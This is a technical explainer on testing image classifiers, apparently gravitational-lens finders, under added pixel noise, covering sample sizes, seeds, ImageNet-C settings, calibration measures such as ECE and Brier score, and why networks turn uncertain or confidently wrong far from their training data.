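A single noise draw is not enough to measure how a network scores a particular image, because some noise patterns make an arc look broken and others leave it intact. Using ten draws per image separates the effect of the noise pattern from that of the image, but it is no substitute for testing more images. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 between images and 0.2 between draws of the same image. With 200 images and one draw each, the standard error of the mean score is 0.025. Ten draws each reduce it only to 0.022, whereas 2,000 images with one draw each reduce it to 0.008. When comparing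 two networks, the tester should give both the same noisy images, so that differences between their scores don't come from different noise draws.

A few hundred images per class are enough to estimate a mean score, but not a small false-positive rate. If none of 300 non-lenses scores above the threshold, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 non-lenses with no false positives.

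A seed is a number that makes a program repeat the same sequence of random draws. Writing it down is easy, and losing such details can make later tests harder to interpret. Lai and colleagues did not keep the lists of recordings used in each of their original training runs. They later used the seed 12345 to draw a fixed sample of 41,068 recordings, but they cannot rule out that the network had trained on some of them, so they do not call the sample an independent test set.

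A seed alone may not reproduce an image if the surrounding software changes. The machine-learning library TensorFlow's catalogue lists a noisy-image dataset with fixed randomness, yet a later version corrected the order of cropping and resizing. Storing the noisy images is safer. They should be in a lossless format, because JPEG compression discards fine detail, and pixel noise is largely fine detail.

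### Noise settings in ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C is the best-known benchmark of this kind for photographs. As *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes it, the benchmark applies 15 kinds of damage to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 50,000 images for each kind. Each kind comes in five severities. The machine-learning library YAMLE contains an adapted version of the code with these settings for noise:

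| Severity | Gaussian noise level, pixel scale 0 to 1 | Gaussian noise level for images of 32 pixels or fewer | Photons in a white pixel, for shot noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 60 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 12 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 3 |

The code adds noise on the original pixel scale and clips the result before any standardisation. ImageNet photographs have a standard deviation of roughly 0.225 on that scale, so the highest Gaussian level is about 1.7 in standardised units, compared with 30 in the lens study. The lens images are mostly dark with a few very bright pixels and can lose more contrast before the galaxy vanishes, but the gap is still large.

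The severities specify the amount of noise, not the S/N. A noise level of 0.18 leaves a zebra on pale grass recognisable but may hide a grey moth on bark. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representation of images, uses Gaussian and shot noise at severity 4 with five seeds. It leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object and makes classification impractical. Testing how a classifier behaves once noise has hidden the event requires severity 5 images, and also noisier images than the scale provides.

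The benchmark is a good model for reproducibility. Its instructions, as copied on the software directory Ecosyste.ms, strongly recommend using the stored images instead of generating new noise, so that every team tests on identical images.

Researchers still use ImageNet-C in 2026, but its results have become harder to interpret. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that most types of damage in ImageNet-C are now familiar to models trained on huge collections of web images, which contain blurred and heavily compressed pictures. Recent models score close to the maximum on benchmarks of this generation, but it is unclear whether they handle unfamiliar images better or were trained on images with the same damage. Anyone testing a classifier built on such a model should find out, where possible, whether its training included added noise.

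### What to report

Another team can repeat a noise test, or compare it with one of its own, if it knows the following details. The 2021 study, for example, is a short account that leaves many of them unspecified.

| Detail to report | In the 2021 lens study |
|---|---|
| Scale of the pixel values, and any clipping or compression | Mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each band; no clipping mentioned |
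| Order of noise and standardisation | Noise added after standardising; no second standardisation mentioned |
| Source of the mean and standard deviation: each image or a fixed set | Unclear |
| S/N formula, and the pixels and feature it covers | "Per pixel", without a formula |
| Noise already in the images, and how the team measured it | Only a typical starting S/N of 20 |
| Type of noise, and its correlation between pixels and bands | Gaussian, added to each pixel; correlation not discussed |
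| Every noise level with its S/N | Range of 0 to 30, or about 20 down to 0.5 |
| Draws per image, seeds, software version and stored images | Software named; draws and seeds not stated |
| Number and kind of events and non-events at each level | General test set described; non-lenses for each network not specified |
| Individual scores, in a file that others can download | Means and standard deviations only |

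## Telling uncertain scores from scattered ones

An uncertain response and a scattered one can have the same mean score of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.9, a search would keep none of the images if they all scored 0.5, but about half of them if the scores were split between 0 and 1. Jacobs and colleagues report a mean of 0.5 with high scatter for Network A, which fits either response or a mixture of the two. Determining which it was would require the individual scores.

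### What the standard deviation can settle

If the mean score is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0 when every score is 0.5, 0.29 when the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 0.5 when half are 0 and half are 1. For any mean m, the standard deviation of scores between 0 and 1 is at most √(m(1 − m)). A standard deviation close to that limit means nearly all the scores are close to 0 or 1.

Intermediate values are ambiguous. The three sets of scores below all have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29, so they would look identical on a graph of means and error bars.

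| Scores | Share above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Half at 0.21, half at 0.79 | 0% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 10% |
| Two-thirds at 0.5, one-sixth at 0, one-sixth at 1 | 17% |

When events and non-events are pooled, the mean and standard deviation of the scores can't distinguish a perfect classifier from a random one. On clean images from a balanced set, a perfect classifier gives half of them a score of 1 and half a score of 0, for a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A classifier that assigns 0 or 1 with equal probability under heavy noise has the same mean and standard deviation. Only calibration error has to be computed on both classes together.

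### A known pattern in white noise

A simple model illustrates how one detector can give uncertain scores and another scattered scores on the same images. The model does not describe Networks A and B.

Suppose every event is the same pattern of light, with brightness s₁ in the first pixel, s₂ in the second, and so on up to s_N. A non-event has no pattern. In both cases, every pixel also has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, called white noise. Real lenses are harder to classify because their arcs differ in shape and lie beside a bright galaxy, but this simplified problem has an exact solution.

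The best detector multiplies each pixel value by the pattern's brightness in that pixel and adds up the products. Call the sum T. If half the images contain the pattern, Bayes' rule turns T into the log-odds

z = (T − E/2) / σ², where E = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N².

T averages E when the pattern is present and 0 when it is absent, so z averages +E/(2σ²) for events and −E/(2σ²) for non-events. The weighted whole-object S/N is d = √E / σ, so these averages are ±d²/2. The noise gives T a standard deviation of σ√E, so z has standard deviation √E / σ = d.

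If the pattern has an S/N of 4 in the clean images, the log-odds average +8 for events and −8 for non-events, with a standard deviation of 4, and the detector is nearly always right. If the total noise rises to k times its clean level, the S/N falls to 4/k. An ideal detector uses the new σ in the formula, so its log-odds shrink towards 0. A fixed detector keeps the clean σ. Its log-odds still average ±8, because the extra noise averages zero, but their standard deviation grows to 4k.

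| Noise, as a multiple of the clean level | Current S/N | Ideal: mean score of events | Ideal: non-events above 0.99 | Fixed: mean score of events | Fixed: non-events above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.08% | 0.97 | 0.08% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.05% | 0.84 | 6% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.60 | practically none | 0.69 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.52 | practically none | 0.58 | 38% |

A score of 0.99 corresponds to log-odds of 4.6. At ten times the noise, the ideal detector's log-odds for non-events average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so 4.6 is almost 12 standard deviations above the mean. The fixed detector's log-odds average −8 with a standard deviation of 40, so 4.6 is 0.31 standard deviations above the mean. The fixed detector therefore scores about 38% of non-events above 0.99, 53% below 0.01, and 9% in between.

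The two detectors' mean scores for events, 0.52 and 0.58, would be hard to tell apart on a graph, but their standard deviations are about 0.10 and 0.48.

The two detectors are equally accurate. The fixed detector's log-odds are always k² times the ideal detector's, so they have the same sign for every image and rank the images in the same order. At ten times the noise, both detectors classify 58% of images correctly, but only the ideal detector's scores match the probability that an image contains the pattern. If half of all images contain the pattern, only 51% of those that the fixed detector scores at 0.99 contain it.

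Because the fixed detector is linear, the noise doesn't change its average log-odds. A neural network has nonlinear layers, so noise can push all its log-odds in one direction, which would produce confident rejection or confident acceptance instead of scatter.

### Testing the log-odds

The ideal detector's log-odds have a variance of d² and, for events, a mean of d²/2, so the variance is twice the mean. Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025) prove in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* that this holds for any calibrated, normally distributed log-likelihood ratios. A log-likelihood ratio is the log-odds minus the contribution of the base rate, so the two are equal on a balanced set. They note that statisticians have known the rule since at least the work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing, and that radar engineers were using it by 1954.

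*The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013), a study of programs that identify people by their voices, derives how the means of calibrated Gaussian values depend on their variance. If the values are calibrated, a value of z must be e^z times as common among events as among non-events. Multiplying a Gaussian curve for the non-events, with mean m and variance v, by e^z gives another Gaussian curve with the same variance and a mean of m + v. Its total area is 1, as a probability distribution requires, only if m = −v/2. The mean for events is therefore +v/2.

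To apply the rule, a tester records the log-odds at each noise level and compares their variance with twice their mean. For the fixed detector at ten times the noise, the variance is 1,600 and twice the mean is 16. Their ratio, 100, equals k², the factor by which the log-odds are too large. The rule applies only if the log-odds are roughly Gaussian in both classes, which the tester can check with a histogram.

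Noé and colleagues also describe the limit in which the two classes become inseparable and both calibrated distributions collapse to a spike at a log-likelihood ratio of 0. On a balanced set, that ratio corresponds to a score of 0.5, the calibrated score for an empty picture.

Log-odds are also worth saving because ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds a score to exactly 1 when its log-odds exceed about 17. In the example, that would happen to about 27% of non-events, and log-odds of 20 and 100 would both be saved as a score of 1.

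### Histograms and shares above a threshold

The most useful plot at each noise level is a pair of histograms of event scores, one for events and one for non-events. The positions of the peaks show which of the four responses the classifier gives. If the two histograms still differ clearly, the noise has not yet hidden the events, and it is too early to name the classifier's response to heavy noise.

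Histograms show extreme scores poorly. With 300 images per class and 20 bins, an average bin holds 15 images, and only two or three images may score above 0.99. If the sample is large enough, the share of images above each threshold the search might use shows the high scores in more detail. This share is the completeness for events and the false-positive rate for non-events. The shares below 0.1 and 0.01 are also needed, because a network that scores every noisy image at 0.5 and one that scores them all at 0.02 both keep nothing at a threshold of 0.9.

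### Mean of the entropies and entropy of the mean

Entropy condenses the shape of a histogram into two numbers. The entropy of an event score p, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The binary entropy H, in bits, is 1 at a score of 0.5, 0.08 at 0.99 or 0.01, and 0 at a score of 0 or 1. The tester calculates H for every image and averages the results, then calculates H for the mean score. Comparing the two values distinguishes uncertain scores from scattered ones with the same mean.

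| Scores of one class | Mean of the entropies | Entropy of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All at 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Ideal detector, events, ten times the noise | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Fixed detector, events, ten times the noise | 0.05 | 0.98 |

A large gap between the two columns means single scores are much more confident than their average. Entropy is the same for p and 1 − p, so it does not distinguish confident rejection from confident acceptance. It also does not depend on the labels. A classifier that gives 60% of noisy lenses a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0 has the same two entropies as one that gives 60% a score of 0 and the rest a score of 1.

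### Repeated draws of one image

Repeated noise draws, say 50 for each of several lenses and non-lenses, show whether scattered scores come from the noise or from the images.

With the fixed detector at ten times the noise, about 53% of the copies of an event score above 0.99 and about 38% score below 0.01, so the classification depends almost entirely on the noise draw. A different classifier could produce nearly the same histogram over the whole test set by scoring the same galaxies near 1 in every draw and the rest near 0. Its scores would depend on something still detectable through the noise, such as the brightness of the nearer galaxy.

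The distinction matters because a survey usually provides one combined image of each object. If the noise draw determines the score, a deeper second exposure could easily reverse it. If a property of the galaxy determines it, the search will favour or exclude the same kind of galaxy throughout the survey. Repeated draws do not show what that property is or whether it is related to lensing. To find out, the tester has to compare the galaxies that score high with those that score low.

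### Calibration error at each noise level

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). For a two-class network, a prediction's confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, and the prediction is correct if the class with that share is the true one. The tester sorts the images into bins by confidence, finds the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of images:

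ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of images in bin b and N is the total. In the known-pattern model at ten times the noise, both detectors are right 58% of the time. The ideal detector's mean confidence is also 0.58, and its ECE is 0. The fixed detector's mean confidence is 0.99, and its ECE is about 0.41.

A classifier can have a low ECE even when it can no longer find anything. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that a predictor can be calibrated by giving every input the base rate. A network that scores every image in a balanced set at 0.5 has an ECE of 0 but cannot find lenses. A high ECE also does not show how a classifier is responding to the noise. A network that scores every image in a balanced set at 0.02 has a confidence of 0.98, an accuracy of 50% and an ECE of 0.48, close to the fixed detector's 0.41.

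ECE also depends on the proportion of events among the images. If one image in 1,000 is an event, the network that always answers 0.02 is right 99.9% of the time, and its ECE falls from 0.48 on a balanced test set to about 0.02. A tester with a balanced test set can estimate the lower figure by giving each non-event 999 times the weight of an event. Both the ECE on the balanced test set and the weighted estimate for the search are worth reporting.

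ECE does not show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) illustrates the problem, though it put wrong labels into a classifier's training data rather than adding noise to images. With clean labels, mean confidence was 6.6 percentage points above accuracy and the ECE was 7.0%. With 10% of labels wrong, confidence was 4.6 points below accuracy, yet the ECE was 6.4%. The ECE alone would not have revealed the change from overconfidence to underconfidence. Each noisy setting had only one training run, but ECE omits the direction of the error however many runs there are. A tester can avoid the problem by also reporting the signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy.

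Small samples inflate the ECE because it uses the absolute size of the gap in each bin, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. If each bin holds 20 images and the true accuracy is near 50%, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.09. The Brier score doesn't use bins. For two classes, it is the average squared difference between the event score and the true label, which is 1 for events and 0 for non-events. At ten times the noise, it is 0.24 for the ideal detector, 0.41 for the fixed one, and 0.25 for a detector that always outputs 0.5. The fixed detector therefore has a worse Brier score than a detector that ignores the image, although it ranks the images as well as the ideal detector does.

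### Measurements on degraded images

Lehmann and colleagues applied these measures to classifiers of satellite and aerial images at successive levels of image damage. They left 16 encoders, which are networks that convert an image into a list of numbers, unchanged and trained a single layer on top of each to classify images from four collections, which have between 10 and 45 classes. They then added clouds, motion blur, or a mixture of photon noise and Gaussian camera noise, each at five severities. They applied the damage to the raw pixels before normalisation, which kept the settings from the training data, as it would in use.

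| Damage | Mean accuracy, clean | Severity 3 | Severity 5 | ECE at severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.08 | Above 0.6 for 7 of 16 encoders |
| Cloud | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.15 | Above 0.2 for 15 of 16 |
| Motion blur | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.47 | Below 0.2 for 13 of 16 |

On clean images, the average ECE was below 0.04. On damaged images, the signed gap was positive for almost every encoder and grew with severity, so the classifiers became more overconfident as they became less accurate. Few of them can have responded to noise with uncertain scores, since those would have lowered confidence along with accuracy. The published averages do not show whether a classifier assigned most noisy images to one class, which with this many classes would be confident acceptance, or spread them over many, which would be scatter. The results apply to unchanged encoders with one added layer, and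 retraining the whole network might alter them.

Lehmann and colleagues also tested whether confidence could at least identify the likely errors. Discarding the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank to zero as severity rose. Another measure of how well confidence ranks errors appeared to recover under noise beyond severity 2. They attribute this to accuracy so close to chance that there was little left to rank. A tester who plots only one measure against noise can see the same false recovery.

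In the known-pattern model, a detector can rank images as well as possible while its scores are badly miscalibrated. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *CRS-Bench*, found a partial version of this in medical images. They tested 15 encoders on skin photographs, retinal photographs and chest X-rays, with five kinds of damage at three severities. They measured ranking by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random event scores higher than a random non-event. Over 43 combinations of encoder and image collection, the loss of ranking quality and the rise in ECE had a correlation of only 0.63. On the skin images, two of the encoders, MedGemma and MedSigLIP, still ranked images well while their ECE rose by 0.113 and 0.094. On the chest X-rays, no encoder's ECE rose by more than 0.038.

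These figures combine noise with blur, compression, low contrast and cropping, so they do not isolate the effect of noise. The noise was also Rician, which arises in magnetic resonance imaging, although none of the collections contains such scans. Unlike unclipped Gaussian noise, it brightens dark areas. The study still shows that measuring the area under the curve is not a substitute for measuring calibration.

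Calibration on clean images is no substitute either, so the tester has to measure calibration afresh at every noise level. Lehmann and colleagues ranked their encoders by ECE on clean images and again under cloud of severity 3. Kendall's τ between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) used small photographs to study the related question of whether properties of a network measured before the damage, including calibration error, predict how much accuracy it will lose. They found that the usefulness of such measures depends strongly on the setting.

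### Watching for a loss of calibration during a search

A noise test compares chosen noise levels, but in a survey the noise can change from night to night without warning. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) describes a running check of calibration that needs only a classifier's scores and the true classes, once they are known.

The first step is to correct the scores using a separate set of images. The correction multiplies the log-odds by a number γ and adds the logarithm of a second number, δ. For a network that separated vehicles from animals in small colour photographs, the best values were γ = 0.17 and δ = 0.89. These turn a raw score of 0.99 into about 0.66, so the network was strongly overconfident even on undamaged pictures.

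After the correction, a chart keeps a running total. For each new image, it adds the logarithm of the ratio of the true class's probability under a chosen kind of miscalibration to its probability under the corrected score. If the total drops below 0, it resets to 0. The chart signals an alarm when the total passes a limit, which the researchers set by simulating a calibrated classifier.

In simulations with one image at a time, charts set to give a false alarm about once in 200 images took an average of 28 to 43 images to detect a doubling or halving of γ or δ. In the main demonstration, the researchers trained the network without birds or aeroplanes, then introduced both from image 3,501. The chart gave its alarm at image 3,533.

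This experiment tested unfamiliar objects rather than noise, but the known-pattern model relates γ to noise. If noise rises to k times its clean level, the correct γ for the fixed detector is 1/k². The chart that Franck and colleagues used in the demonstration is designed to detect a γ of one half, which corresponds to noise about 1.4 times the clean level. Charts for a smaller δ or a larger γ gave no alarm in the same experiment.

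A lens search would benefit more slowly from the chart, because the chart needs the true class of each image and astronomers usually inspect only high-scoring candidates. The total would omit lenses that the network rejects, so a drift towards confident rejection could go unnoticed unless someone also inspected a random sample of low-scoring images or mixed simulated lenses into the search.

### Assigning a result to a response

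The table below applies to the noisiest levels, where the histograms for events and non-events nearly coincide. The cut-offs are working conventions, and a tester should set them before looking at the results. At ten times the noise, the ideal detector's response counts as uncertain, since about 96% of its scores lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The fixed detector's response counts as scattered, since about 96% of its scores lie below 0.1 or above 0.9.

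| Response | Event scores, in each class | Mean score | Standard deviation | Mean of the entropies; entropy of the mean | ECE on a balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | At least 90% between 0.3 and 0.7 | Near 0.5 | Small | Both near 1 | Near 0 |
| Scattered | At least 90% below 0.1 or above 0.9, with at least a third at each end | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Near 0; near 1 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
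| Confident rejection | At least 90% below 0.1 | Near 0 | Small | Both low | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Confident acceptance | At least 90% above 0.9 | Near 1 | Small | Both low | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Mixed | Any other pattern | Any | Any | Any | Any; publish the histograms |

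## Why some networks turn uncertain and others confident

Two results about neural networks seem to predict opposite outcomes for a noise test. In one, the outputs for unfamiliar images drift towards a constant, cautious value, which is an event score of 0.5 for a network trained on equal numbers of events and non-events. In the other, a very common type of network becomes almost certain of some class once its input is far enough from the training data. Each result holds under its own conditions, and a noise test can meet either set of conditions, depending on how strong the noise is and whether the software rescales the noisy images.

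### Reversion to the class shares

Suppose a classifier had to give every image the same event score p, and a share π of its training images contained the event. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a constant score averages

−π ln p − (1 − π) ln(1 − p).

This is smallest at p = π. The best constant score is therefore 0.5 if half the training images contain the event, and 0.02 if one in 50 does. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) use the term "optimal constant solution" for the best prediction that ignores the input. They hypothesize that the predictions of networks with large inputs, such as images, tend to move towards it as the inputs become less like the training data.

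The researchers tested the idea on eight datasets: two of general photographs, two of living things and objects, and one each of household furnishings, skin lesions, faces and product reviews. Most of the unfamiliar inputs were natural variations, such as sketches in place of photographs or skin images from another country. Only the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and the faces were artificially damaged. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to tell the test inputs from the training inputs. Its score was 0.5 when it could not tell them apart and 1 when it always could. As this score rose, the networks' outputs moved closer to the optimal constant solution. This held for three loss functions and for both image and text networks.

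The team calculated the distance from the constant for each input, then averaged the distances. For a two-class network with a balanced training set, this average in bits is 1 minus the mean entropy, so scattered scores would keep it high. The result for the eight datasets therefore describes individual outputs.

### Shrinking features and constant biases

A typical layer multiplies the features it receives by a matrix of weights, adds constants called biases and applies a simple nonlinear function. After training, the weights produce large outputs for only a few combinations of features, those that training images often produce. An unfamiliar image's features only partly match these combinations, so the multiplication in each layer shrinks them further. By the last layers, they are so small that the biases, which are the same for every image, determine most of the output.

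Kang and colleagues examined the layers of a four-layer network that classified rotated handwritten digits and a 20-layer network that classified CIFAR-10 images with added noise. In the later layers, the weighted features became smaller as the rotation or noise increased, and a smaller share of each feature vector lay in the directions the weights respond to. The researchers also calculated the network's output with the features near its end set to zero, leaving only the biases, and found that it closely matched the optimal constant solution. A larger network for ImageNet photographs showed the same trends on sketches and artistic renditions.

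The researchers also trained networks to predict a number together with its variance. As the inputs became stranger, the predicted variance grew towards the wide variance of the training labels. This is evidence against a simpler possible explanation, that small features just produce small raw outputs, which the softmax function turns into nearly equal class shares. A general shrinking of outputs would not explain why the predicted variance grew.

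Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale features and so might undo the shrinkage. To test this, the team trained otherwise identical networks without normalisation, with batch normalisation and with layer normalisation. All three versions showed similar trends when the digits were rotated and when noise was added to the CIFAR-10 images.

The mathematical argument for the biases is weaker than the measurements. For a simplified two-class network with a single bias at its output, Kang and colleagues prove that the bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples nearest the decision boundary, which are the hardest to classify. The bias reflects the class shares of the whole training set only if these examples have about the same mix of classes, which a balanced training set does not guarantee.

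### Growing confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove the opposite result for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. A network that combines ReLUs with ordinary convolutional and pooling layers is piecewise linear, which means that it divides the space of possible images into a finite number of regions, and within each region the log-odds are a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

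Now take an image x and multiply all its pixel values by a growing factor α. The image moves outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the log-odds of a two-class network are

z = α(v · x) + c,

where v holds the weights for that region, v · x is the weighted sum of the original pixels, and c is a constant. If v · x is positive, the event score approaches 1 as α grows, and if it is negative, the score approaches 0. The proof excludes the rare images for which v · x is exactly 0, and regions where two classes have identical weights, which the researchers consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

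The theorem does not specify which class the network becomes confident in or how large α must be. It also requires pixel values to have no upper limit, whereas a photograph's values usually stay between 0 and 1. Hein and his co-authors therefore tested networks within that range on images of pure noise. Half were training images with their pixels shuffled, and half had uniformly random pixels. They smoothed all the images and stretched the values back to the full range, which made the noise blotchy rather than grainy. In a separate test, they multiplied unsmoothed random images by increasing factors until the network was 99.9% confident.

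| Training images | Mean confidence, real test images | Mean confidence, noise images | Median factor needed for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.5 |
| SVHN, house numbers | 0.980 | 0.720 | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10, photographs in 10 classes | 0.949 | 0.825 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes | 0.751 | 0.614 | 9.9 |

Confidence here is the share of the highest-scoring class. In every row it is lower for noise than for real images, as the reversion hypothesis predicts, but still far above the 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100 that the optimal constant solution would give. A confidence limit that kept 95% of the real CIFAR-10 images also let through 82% of the noise images, while the equivalent limit for MNIST let through practically none.

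Confidence also stayed high when Hein and colleagues clipped the multiplied images back to values between 0 and 1. Each of the four networks gave at least 98.7% of these images a confidence above 95%. The original pixel values were all positive, so multiplying and clipping turned many pixels white. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the pixels reach the upper limit of 1. These nearly white images differ greatly from pictures with added Gaussian noise, so the confidence results do not apply to a noise test.

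### Input size against input pattern

One result comes from rotating a digit, which changes the pattern but hardly changes the size of the pixel values. The other comes from multiplying an image by α, which changes only the size of those values. Strong Gaussian noise changes both pattern and size, unless the software standardises the image again.

The proof for ReLU networks also works for a straight line that starts at a real image and heads in the direction of a noise pattern. If the noise level is σ, the log-odds far enough along the line are

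z = c + σr,

where c comes from the biases and the original picture, and r is the network's response to that noise pattern at a level of 1. Kang and colleagues give a reason for r to be small, since unfamiliar patterns shrink on their way through the layers. The ReLU theorem implies that σr eventually dominates however small r is, as long as it is not 0. With c = 0 and r = 0.02, for example, the event score is 0.505 at a noise level of 1, 0.65 at 30 and 0.998 at 300.

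The equation also shows how the four responses to noise can arise. Scores stay near 0.5 while c and σr are both small. At higher noise levels, scores scatter if r is positive for some noise patterns and negative for others. The network confidently rejects all the images if r is negative for nearly every pattern, and accepts them all if r is nearly always positive. A ReLU network whose inputs keep growing can therefore give uncertain scores only up to some noise level.

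*Exactness at Inference*, a 2026 paper on how models behave outside their training data, treats both results as correct in different conditions. It argues that a network without evidence either continues its last linear piece or returns a default learned from the training data. It describes the default as more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than an extreme one.

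Normalisation layers affect how far σr can grow. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that layer normalisation keeps all later features within fixed limits, so confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to 1. Batch normalisation sets no such limits after training, because it applies a stored mean and spread from the training data, and an input thirty times too large stays too large. Even with a fixed limit, confidence can be very high. If the log-odds cannot exceed 10, the event score can still reach 0.99995.

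A network can also revert to a constant that is not the optimal one. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies models that classify the rows of a table by comparing them with labelled example rows. It proves that such a model gives the same prediction for all queries sufficiently unlike the examples, provided that its attention to the examples no longer depends on the query. The proposition does not require this shared prediction to equal the class shares. These models are very different from a lens finder, but Network B could similarly be reverting to a constant near 0 rather than to the optimal one.

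### What the accounts predict for the lens finders

Jacobs and colleagues trained both networks on roughly equal numbers of lenses and non-lenses, so the optimal constant solution is about 0.5 for each. Reverting to it would give both networks uncertain scores. Network A's mean score is consistent with this, but the high scatter around the mean is not, and neither are Network B's scores. Reversion to the class shares would produce an event score of 0.02 only if the training set had 49 non-lenses for every lens.

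The ReLU theorem is compatible with both Network A's scattered scores and Network B's confident rejection, but it would have been equally compatible with confident acceptance. It applies only if the networks use ReLUs or similar units, as most convolutional networks do. The noise also enlarged the inputs to about thirty times their usual spread, unless the team standardised them again.

Network B's behaviour must therefore have a further cause. One possibility is its biases, which could favour "no lens" despite the balanced training set if its hardest training images were mostly non-lenses, such as spiral galaxies with arc-like arms. Because the two sets of non-lenses differed so much, a more likely cause is that noise resembles the images Network B learned to reject.

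Kang and colleagues found an exception that shows how this could happen. They trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs moved the estimates towards the optimal constant solution, but adding impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, moved them away from it. As the noise increased, the network gave higher ages, and the features in one of its internal layers grew instead of shrinking. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. They did not test this explanation, but the growing features indicate that the network was responding to the noise as if it were familiar.

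Network B may have learned to treat grain as a sign of a non-lens. Its non-lenses were random sources from the survey, many of them presumably fainter than the large ellipticals in its lens images. If the team standardised each image separately, that would have stretched the images of faint sources the most and amplified their background noise, so grain would have been a useful sign of a non-lens. In Network A's training set, the same kind of elliptical appeared in both classes, so grain would have been about equally common in each and of little use for telling them apart.

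The blur test gives this idea some support. Blur removes grain, and it raised Network B's mean event score for non-lenses to about 0.5, whereas noise lowered it. But blur also makes a spiral look more like a smooth elliptical, which could raise the score even if grain had no effect. The idea is also much weaker if the team used one mean and one standard deviation for the whole training set, because faint images would not have been stretched more than bright ones.

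### One feature averaged over 10,000 noisy pixels

The following calculation illustrates how noise can push every image's score in the same direction. It is not a model of Network B.

Suppose a small filter slides over an image of 100 by 100 pixels and, at each of the 10,000 positions, gives an output that is pure Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A ReLU then sets the negative outputs to 0. What remains has a mean of

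σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.40σ

and a standard deviation of about 0.58σ. The network averages all 10,000 values to get one feature. Averaging leaves the mean at 0.40σ but divides the standard deviation by √10,000 = 100, to about 0.0058σ, which is only 1.5% of the mean. Nearly every noisy image therefore has the same value for this feature, whatever galaxy it shows.

The feature's weight in the log-odds determines whether the network turns uncertain or confident. At σ = 30, the feature averages about 12, with a standard deviation of 0.18.

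| Weight of the feature | Its contribution to the log-odds | Event score if everything else adds up to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −6.0, give or take 0.09 | 0.003 |
| −0.01 | −0.12, give or take 0.002 | 0.47 |
| +0.5 | +6.0, give or take 0.09 | 0.997 |

A negative weight makes the network reject confidently, a positive weight makes it accept confidently, and a weight close to 0 leaves the score uncertain. Without the ReLU, positive and negative noise would cancel in the average, as they do in the known-pattern model's fixed detector, and the feature would have a mean of 0.

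The scale of the input matters as much as the sign of the weight. If the software standardises the noisy image again, so that σ is 1, the feature with a weight of −0.5 contributes only −0.2, and the event score is 0.45. The same network would appear uncertain with this step and confident without it.

In a real network, neighbouring positions of a filter share pixels, so their outputs are not independent. For a filter of 3 by 3 pixels, this could make the scatter up to about three times as large, which is still small compared with the mean. A real network also has many features, and their contributions can cancel if their weights have different signs. Networks A and B pass their features to fully connected layers, which can weight each position differently instead of taking a plain average. The calculation applies only to the extent that those weights share a sign.

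### Networks trained on heavy noise

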